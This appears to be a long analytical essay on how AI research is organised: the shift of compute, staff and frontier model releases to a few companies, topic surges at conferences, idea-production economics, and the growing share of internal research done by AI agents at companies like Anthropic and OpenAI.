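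A program that follows a long chain of if-then rules gains much less from a graphics chip, because each step may depend on the one before. Graphics chips therefore sped up one approach to AI more than others, although their makers originally designed them for a different market.

Hardware only partly explains why neural networks were neglected and later succeeded. Minsky and Papert's mathematical criticism also damaged the networks' reputation, and AlexNet needed ImageNet's large collection of labelled images, which earlier researchers didn't have. A more general weakness of the argument is that people usually recognise a hardware lottery only after the neglected idea has succeeded. An idea that is failing today for lack of the right chip looks much like a bad idea, so it is hard to know how common such cases are.

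A larger community probably strengthens the effect. Chip designers and programmers have more reason to serve an approach with 100,000 users than one with 100. A student who chooses the popular approach can download fast, well-tested code, while a student who tries something else may spend a year writing her own. Her method then has to compete with that engineering as well as with the rival idea.

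### Sudden changes of topic

Despite its size, the AI research field has recently changed direction very quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban, who studied 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025, describe these changes as "topical phase transitions", in which a topic stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences within one to three years. Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, they found that 30 (13.5%) had surged, meaning that their annual number of papers had at least tripled by 2025.

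That definition is easier to meet than it sounds. The conferences together published about 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple its count while its share of all papers grew by only about a third. Khanbayov and Kurban also count some near-identical labels separately, such as "diffusion model" and "diffusion models", so there may have been fewer than thirty distinct surges.

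A topic's share of papers shows whether it is growing faster than the field as a whole. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from under 4% of the total in 2022 to about 19% in 2025, and papers on diffusion models rose from about 1.5% to 10.6%. The number of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew almost ninefold between 2017 and 2025, but their share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

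Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for early warnings. They flagged a topic if it was new, had recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, appeared at three or more of the conferences and had between 5 and 300 papers a year. Of the 71 topics flagged in 2022, 19 (27%) went on to triple, about twice as many as would be expected from picking topics at random. The rules caught 63% of the topics that tripled but missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because it wasn't new enough. The test covers only one period, the keywords depend on each community's vocabulary, and the count excludes workshops, where new topics often appear first.

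These surges are compatible with crowding. Chu and Evans found that new papers in large fields rarely become famous, and those that do get there almost at once rather than gradually. Researchers who all watch the same scores may similarly ignore most new ideas and then adopt one at the same time.

### Whether AI research has become less varied

Measurements from 2026 give mixed evidence of convergence. Khanbayov and Kurban find that the five leading topics at ACL, the language conference, have taken a steadily growing share of its papers, while older specialities, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to, have stopped growing or shrunk. At NeurIPS, language models became the largest topic, but established areas such as optimisation continued to produce many papers.

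Across all five conferences, the number of papers without "language model" among their keywords nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,100. So language models took a much larger share of the field without reducing the amount of other work. A large field can also support specialities that a small one can't, because a speciality with a few hundred researchers can sustain its own conference. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts how supporters of deep learning founded ICLR in 2013 as a conference dedicated to the subject.

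Growth also creates new specialities inside the dominant topic. The number of papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, rose from 1 to 97 in two years. The number on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a network, rose from 13 to 100.

Whether this counts as variety depends heavily on how one draws the boundaries between topics. A common measure of diversity is the effective number of topics:

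effective number = 1 / sum of (each topic's share)²

Suppose that language models account for 4% of all papers and 100 other topics divide the rest equally. The effective number of topics is then about 92. If the share of language models rises to 19%, the effective number falls to 23. But if those language model papers really belong to ten equally large specialities, the effective number rises from 92 to 98. The same papers can therefore show either a severe loss of variety or a slight gain, depending on how they are classified.

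Li and colleagues found that five AI subfields drew increasingly on other disciplines between 2000 and 2024 and became more different from one another in influence and patterns of collaboration. This counts against the idea that AI research has simply become more insular. But a medical paper and a robotics paper can draw on different disciplines and still use nearly identical neural networks, so AI research may be spreading to more subjects while relying on fewer methods.

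### Separating size from success

After 2012, the AI research community grew enormously and deep learning began to outperform other methods. Either change could have narrowed the field. Chu and Evans provide the best evidence that size itself has a narrowing effect, because most of their data predate the deep learning boom and many of the fields they studied have little to do with AI. But they measured citations, and researchers can cite the same classic papers while working on different problems.

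In the dataset study, however, Koch and colleagues found that concentration rose even after they allowed for the size of each task's community, so larger communities within each task can't be the whole explanation. Growth of the whole field might still have contributed, for instance by overloading the reviewers who judge papers on every task.

A better test would compare subfields, using the same topic definitions from before 2012 onwards. If a subfield's topics narrowed once deep learning began to outperform other methods, while its number of researchers stayed flat, the success of deep learning would be the more likely cause. If the topics narrowed in a subfield that grew quickly but where deep learning brought little improvement, the more likely cause would be size. The best test would use a sudden change in the number of researchers for an unrelated reason, such as a government programme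 that doubled the doctoral places in one subfield but not in its neighbours.

Success and suitable hardware probably explain why the field converged on deep learning in particular, while size more plausibly explains why other ideas now struggle to get attention. A future rival to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, would help to test this. State space models are one alternative, and they can process long texts with much less calculation. The five conferences published 42 papers on them in 2025, up from 11 the year before. If such a rival became clearly better on the standard benchmarks and researchers moved to it within a year or two, that would suggest they had been following success all along. If they stayed with the transformer, the field's size, or the tools and habits built up around the older design, would be a more likely explanation.

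## How a few companies came to direct frontier research

Researchers would have to test a rival to the transformer at full scale to show that it can compete, and only a few companies can afford that test. These companies employ a tiny part of the AI research community, so the community's size is a poor guide to who directs frontier research.

According to Stanford HAI, industry wrote only 11.5% of the AI papers with known affiliations in 2024, compared with academia's 68.1%, but it produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Academia produced one of those models, collaborations between industry and academia produced five, and other organisations produced two.

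The list of notable models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost over $1 million to train, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. The criteria on users and cost favour companies, which can get a model onto the list partly by spending money. The categories also hide some academic work. A model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry, so a model with one academic and four industry authors counts as industry's. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the notable models of 2025, and the University of Illinois to three.

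These biases are too small to explain a ratio of 87 to one. Releases are also concentrated within industry. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 models. A count of papers doesn't show this because it counts a student's experiment on a few chips the same as a project that took hundreds of people and a large data centre.

### The cost of working at full scale

The shift to industry began well before ChatGPT. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic-only teams had become less common in the topics that need the most compute, especially large general-purpose models, and that academics increasingly worked with pre-trained models released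 by companies. Besiroglu and colleagues expected universities to contribute fewer new techniques and less criticism of companies' models as a result.

Both studies cover a period when the largest companies had far fewer chips than they do now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

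| Developer | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (also called xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI has the strongest evidence because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. That power grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses them for cloud customers too.

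About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to answering users. Half of its year-end total is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take one chip about 475 years. It would take under five hours if all 870,000 chips could work on it at once, and almost five years for a university lab with 100 chips.

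The advantage goes beyond the final training run. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only way to find out is to try it at several sizes. A company can run hundreds of such trials and drop the failures. An academic team with the same idea may be able to test it only on a model too small for the result to persuade anyone.

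Compute spending and contracts have grown accordingly, to a scale no university could match. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), citing the company's filing for its public share sale, reports $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute.

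The five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The best estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The article puts the world's working total at about 16 million if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, which would give the five developers 38% or 51% of it. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, biology and robotics. Outsiders therefore have plenty of compute in total, but it is spread among thousands of owners, and most of it is used to serve customers.

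The leading developers' share may rise quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. After t years their share is

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. This is an illustration, and the trend would run into limits. Once these companies used most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its investment every year, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion.

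The companies that train frontier models also depend on a few other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with much of its capacity and are among its largest shareholders, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Cloud providers affect which developers can stay at the frontier by deciding whom to supply and when, though they don't choose Anthropic's research topics.

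### How people, data and products followed

Researchers followed the compute into industry. According to Ahmed and colleagues, 21% of people with new AI doctorates took industry jobs in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Pay is an obvious reason, but a researcher who wants to test an idea on a very large model may also have nowhere else to go. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay and promised his new laboratory as much compute as any competitor had.

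A product that many people use then produces both money and data. OpenAI has around one billion users, whose requests show what people want from a model and where it fails. Universities can recruit volunteers to test a model, but not on that scale. A model's answers are also valuable data. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks those customers probably include other AI developers that train their own models on Claude's responses.

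Some training data no longer comes from the internet. Companies build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, that a model practises and is scored on. Anthropic has a team that builds these environments and manages outside suppliers of them. In early 2026, xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label data. A private collection of practice tasks gives its owner an advantage because rivals can't download it like a web page and have to pay to reproduce it.

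The companies also use their own models for research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's researchers can also work with models it has not yet released. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, and few academic grants could cover costs that grow that fast.

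### What the companies no longer publish

Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Outsiders usually accessed 45 of the 95 through an API, which lets them send requests and receive answers without having a copy of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, amount of training data and training time for several of their largest models.

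Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. Outsiders also have to choose research topics without knowing what companies have already done. Companies rarely publish their failures, so a university team may spend a year on an idea that three of them have already abandoned. Or it may discover a method that one of them has used for two years. When only a company's employees know something important, the easiest way to learn it is to hire them, which gives companies another reason to compete for the same people.

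### How many people do frontier research

Staff numbers at these companies are uncertain and hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of figures from company statements and press reports, aims to count full-time permanent staff and exclude part-time data contractors. But OpenAI's total includes support staff such as lawyers and recruiters, while people who do the same jobs for Google DeepMind may work elsewhere in Google and go uncounted. Companies also report their numbers only occasionally, so to estimate revenue per employee, Epoch AI had to assume that staff numbers had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

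The best recent headcount figure is Anthropic's, because its share prospectus had to include one. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, up from around 40 in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Its headcount therefore doubled roughly every seven and a half months, far faster than any plausible growth rate for the research community as a whole. The Information reported intermediate figures of 300 employees for Anthropic and 770 for OpenAI, apparently in late 2023.

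Most of the 5,300 are not researchers, and Anthropic's total does not separate them out. A rough estimate is possible from its job advertisements, 12% of which were for research in March 2026. Suppose that half of the 300 people in 2023 were researchers, that nobody left, and that 12% of the 5,000 people hired since then were researchers too. Anthropic would now have

150 + 0.12 × 5,000 = 750 researchers

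The share was probably higher in earlier years, when the company had fewer products to sell. At 25% of hires, the total would be 1,400.

If the other four developers in the table each had a similar number, the five together would employ between about 3,750 and 7,000 researchers. Their numbers may well differ, and including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could double the total. It is also unclear who counts as a researcher. An engineer who keeps a training run going on 100,000 chips may be classed as infrastructure staff, though the research would stop without her. A reasonable range is 4,000 to 15,000 people worldwide, or between one and four for every hundred people who publish AI research in a year. The range is wide mostly because it depends on assumptions that nobody outside the companies can check.

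Far fewer people decide what those thousands work on. At Anthropic, the seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so any four of them can decide those matters if they agree. An independent trust elects most of the board, which limits the founders' control somewhat. Below the board, whoever allocates compute has great influence, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

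### What the companies are hiring for

Job advertisements show where the companies are expanding. For *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. The largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", meaning sales and related work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
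|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising about 700 roles, since its 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of the total. Roughly 50 of the roles were in research. But one listing for a "research engineer" might lead to ten hires or none, and the best-known researchers probably never answer advertisements. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a smaller survey by Lindsay, found only seven research postings across OpenAI's ten named research teams. The teams might have been full or hiring privately, or OpenAI might have been moving from research to products. Lindsay leaned towards the last explanation, because OpenAI was also advertising 31 jobs in product engineering.

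A company can expand its research even as research jobs fall as a share of its staff, if its total staff grows faster than the share falls. But the falling share suggests that customers have more influence than before. Sales staff learn what buyers will pay for, and what they learn affects which abilities the company gives its next model. Serving customers also takes chips that researchers could use. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to research and training in 2025 than in 2024, because it needed more to serve its users.

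The postings also differ by company. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device with a camera and seven in robotics, and Google DeepMind had nine for a robotics programme that seems to involve a humanoid with dexterous hands. Anthropic's openings were mostly for improving its existing products. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six Chinese companies and concludes that they still rely on Nvidia chips while exploring domestic ones. ByteDance, for instance, wanted a specialist to get more performance out of its graphics chips. The shortage of compute seems to influence hiring in both countries.

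### Whether companies study fewer topics

If a few companies choose the direction, it matters whether they explore as widely as universities do. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?* They took AI papers from arXiv, used a program to infer topics from the words in the abstracts, and compared the mix of topics in papers from companies and universities. One of their measures of diversity is

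diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic i × share of topic j × distance between i and j)

where two topics are far apart if they rarely occur together. Suppose that a company divides its papers equally between language models and image generators, with a distance of 0.2 between them. Counting the pair in both orders, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A university that divides its papers between language models and the ethics of medical diagnosis, with a distance of 0.8, scores 0.4, although each studies two topics.

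Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors were less diverse and more influential than those from universities. Companies specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, AI's effects on society, and applications in areas such as health. The study also found that AI research as a whole had stopped becoming more diverse.

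A company has good reason to work on the methods that benefit most from its chips and data. If other researchers then cite and extend its papers, its choices narrow research elsewhere too. The study can't show that this happened, because academics might have moved to deep learning anyway once it began to win on benchmarks. Counting preprints also misses any work that companies chose not to publish. This is a much bigger limitation now than it was in 2020, since a company might explore twenty unusual ideas and publish none of them. Repeating the comparison with papers from 2026 could make companies' research look narrower when they had only become more secretive.

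The job postings partly avoid this problem, and they show companies expanding into robots, chips and cameras. These are new uses and new machines that probably rely on much the same kind of neural network, so they are weak evidence that companies are exploring different methods.

### Falling citations and open models

Citation counts seem to contradict the idea that companies lead the field. Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 19 of 2022's, but only six of 2024's. Two such counts would typically differ by about four papers by chance, so the fall of eleven between 2021 and 2024 is probably real.

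Secrecy could explain the fall, because researchers can't cite methods that companies don't publish. The fall came in the same years that companies stopped publishing training code and parameter counts. But companies may also have lost some influence over what other researchers read. Google and Meta used to account for most downloads of the leading models on Hugging Face, and now account for a fairly small share. Stanford HAI's classification of papers may also have contributed. Google appears on seven of the top papers of 2024, more than Stanford HAI's total for all of industry, so papers that companies wrote with universities seem to be counted in a separate category. If so, more collaboration with universities would lower industry's figure even if companies lost no influence.

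Secrecy seems more likely than lost influence to be the main cause of the fall in citations to company papers, since academics depend on company models more than they used to. Researchers could check this by counting the academic papers that use a company's model in their experiments, whether or not they cite a company paper. If that number kept rising while citations fell, lost influence would be a poor explanation.

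The stronger counter-evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months. Neither delay matters much for most academic purposes. A doctoral student can study a nearly current model's internal workings, retrain it on new data or look for ways to break its safeguards, most of which she couldn't do through an API.

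Companies make nearly all of these models, however, and they decide which ones exist. A student usually can't find out how different pre-training data would have changed a model, because the download contains the finished model but not the data or the failed attempts. She also depends on companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek continuing to give models away.

A few organisations outside the large companies do train models from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The result doesn't put the nonprofit at the frontier, because it covers only some benchmarks and Grok 4 dates from 2025, but it shows that a much smaller team can find improvements that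 don't depend on having the most chips. The large companies can then apply the same improvements to much bigger models.

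## How much additional researchers speed up capability progress

Doubling a frontier company's research staff won't necessarily make its models improve twice as fast. Some of the new researchers will try the same ideas as their colleagues, the remaining improvements may be harder to find than the earlier ones, and everyone has to share the company's chips. Economists use a standard equation, the idea production function, to model duplicated effort and ideas getting harder to find.

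### Crowding and harder ideas

The equation relates the rate of technical progress to research effort and to the progress already made:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technique in a field. In AI it could be efficiency, in which case A doubles when a model with the same test scores takes half as much compute to produce. R is research effort, such as the number of full-time researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much total research output rises when more people work at the same time, and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find as A rises.

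Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, a field that was improving by 10% a year now improves by 20%. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises only to about 14%, because people duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.

Suppose that R stays fixed and β is 1. The same researchers then add the same absolute amount to A every year, so A grows linearly rather than exponentially. If A starts at 1 and rises by 1 a year, it grows by 100% in the first year but by only 10% in the year after it reaches 10.

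To keep A growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. In continuous terms, this means

growth rate of R = (β / λ) × growth rate of A

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 1, research effort has to double every year for A to double every year. If r is 2, effort has to grow by only about 41% a year.

A single wave of hiring therefore brings improvements forward without permanently speeding up the field. Suppose R doubles overnight and then grows as it would have anyway. Progress is faster for a while, but researchers also reach the harder ideas sooner, so the growth rate gradually returns to its old value. In the long run, A is 2^r times as high as it would have been.

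### Estimates from chips and software

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Across various industries, products and firms, it found that research effort rose a lot while research productivity fell sharply. Maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

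Chip research still had high returns as measured by r. An 18-fold increase in research effort over about 45 years is growth of 6.6% a year, while chip density that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year. Dividing density's continuous growth rate by that of research effort gives an r of about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find in a field where extra effort is still very productive.

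That comparison gives the ratio of λ to β but neither number separately. An r of 5 fits both λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. The difference matters to a company that wants results next year, because doubling its staff would double its rate of progress in the first case but raise it by only 41% in the second. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier economic estimates of the exponent on research effort, which range from 0.10 to 0.85. Doubling effort would speed up progress by 7% at the low end and 80% at the high end. Many of these studies counted patents or compared whole countries, so their estimates apply only loosely to AI.

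Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied software directly, including Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They measured how much the computation Stockfish needed to play equally well fell between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency mostly rose gradually, then jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. A smooth equation fits such a jump poorly, and they proposed statistical models that allow for it.

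*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises earlier software results, which include computer vision and chess, as an r of about 1.25. It sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. If that range is centred on 0.32, β could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, and r from 0.4 to 4. Permanently doubling research effort would then eventually multiply efficiency by anywhere from about 1.3 to 16.

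More data of the same kind may not reduce this uncertainty much, because it is unclear whose effort to count. For chess, R could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. The small group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, and a faster-growing R makes each unit of effort look less productive. Researchers in these fields also had increasing computing power for experiments, and a calculation that leaves it out attributes its contribution to the researchers.

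Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort explained the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that extra researchers make no difference. This is hard to believe, and more likely the records are too short and too smooth to show the effect.

### Better methods and bigger training runs

In AI there is a further complication, because a model can improve when researchers find a better way to train it or when the company simply uses more chips. Only the better method counts as an increase in A. Analysts often multiply the two together:

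effective compute = A × training compute

If a company halves the compute it needs for a given result and doubles the compute it uses, it quadruples its effective compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the compute needed to match the pre-training performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also collect other estimates, which differ widely. I calculated the last two columns below from those estimates. For the share from better methods, I assumed that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in the middle of the range since 2010. For r, I assumed that research effort triples each year.

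| What improved | Improvement in A per year | Share of growth in effective compute due to better methods | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5× | 21% | 0.4 |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5× | 38% | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, 2024 estimate | 3× | 42% | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 45% | 1.1 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 60% | 2.1 |

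Better methods and more compute are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Analysts usually can't observe A, so they attribute to methods any growth in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. Some of that growth may come from better data. Methods have also improved faster for large models than for small ones, as the first two rows show. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new method brings no benefit until training compute has grown enough to use it. In that case, even a very good research team would eventually stop making progress if its supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and they might find different methods if they expected their supply to stay fixed.

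The assumption that research effort triples each year is based on the frontier companies, whose staff grew two- to threefold a year, and on the world's stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold a year. The number of people who publish AI research has grown far more slowly, perhaps 10% a year. If R is the number of these people, a tripling of A each year implies an r of about 11.5 instead of 1. Neither measure of R is quite right. Frontier companies' staff are too narrow a group, because the companies also use ideas that outsiders publish, but the count of everyone who publishes includes people such as radiologists testing tumour detectors, who contribute little to the efficiency of language models.

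### Whether researchers can substitute for chips

Like OpenAI, the Chinese developer MiniMax uses most of its research compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 12% of MiniMax's research and development compute, excluding one family of video models. Research effort therefore has at least two inputs, people and compute, and the value of another researcher depends on how well each can substitute for the other.

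They are substitutes if good researchers can make do with fewer chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or by testing an idea on a small model and extrapolating. They are complements if every promising idea eventually needs an expensive test near full scale, because extra people then spend their time waiting for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. A common formula is

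R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. If the two have equal weight and compute stays fixed, more labour multiplies research effort as follows.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0 (perfect complements) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 1.0× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
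| 100× | 1.0× | 2.0× | 10× | 35× |

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, has little effect on how much a company speeds up progress by doubling its staff, unless the two are almost perfect complements. It has a very large effect if AI systems supply the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers.

For ordinary hiring, the weight on labour matters more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending in general. Frontier AI developers spend a much larger share on machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If σ is 1 and labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the researchers raises R by 26%. With r at 1, methods would eventually be 26% better than otherwise. If methods improve threefold a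 year anyway, that puts the company only about two and a half months ahead. Doubling both researchers and compute would put it about seven and a half months ahead. Every input to these figures is uncertain, but they suggest that hiring alone gains little time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from company data. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily replace people with chips should buy far more compute per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should change little. So σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

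The simplest version of the model gave σ = 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But frontier AI models had grown, so a realistic test of a new idea needed more compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while frontier models need a hundred times more of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

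The second version of the model seems more realistic, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, even though it is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They also counted all employees, including sales staff, assuming that researchers made up a constant share of the total.

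The finding that people and compute are substitutes is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make people and compute complements. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but that overstates the similarity for the compute-price check.

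It would be more convincing to run an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams more people and others more chips, then compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, and suggest instead asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### AI agents as research labour

So far L has meant people. AI agents, which are models that can carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code, loosen the link between headcount and research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider an agent that can fully replace a human researcher:

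L = human researchers + (A × compute for running agents) / compute that one agent needs

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 2,000 AI agents, each of which does the work of one researcher. If a better method halves the computing power each agent needs, the same chips can run 4,000 agents, and the company's research labour rises from the equivalent of 3,000 researchers to 5,000 without any hiring.

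Today's agents can't fully replace a researcher, but they can do part of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much they do there. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work is fully autonomous. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee.

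These figures are self-reported. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the result would be too high, although this bias would have to grow much stronger between February and August to explain the whole increase.

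Claude's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose that the index measures shares of working time, that the tasks Claude leads now take people no time, and that everything else takes as long as before. Research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If the tasks on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, the speed-up would be about 2.4. As those tasks got faster still, the remaining tenth of the work would increasingly limit the speed-up.

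OpenAI reports its researchers' use of agents in dollars, at the prices outside customers pay. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The median was near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, judging by a chart on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

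A researcher who spends ten times as much on agents does not necessarily discover ten times as much. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments, but the company's compute grew over the same period, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

### Why output has risen less than activity

OpenAI has said that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures of activity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Anthropic found one reason for the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review of it became the bottleneck.

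The reported gains are also smaller for measures closer to research output. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Its staff estimated in the spring that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a broader survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. All of these figures are self-reported, and the people surveyed do different jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

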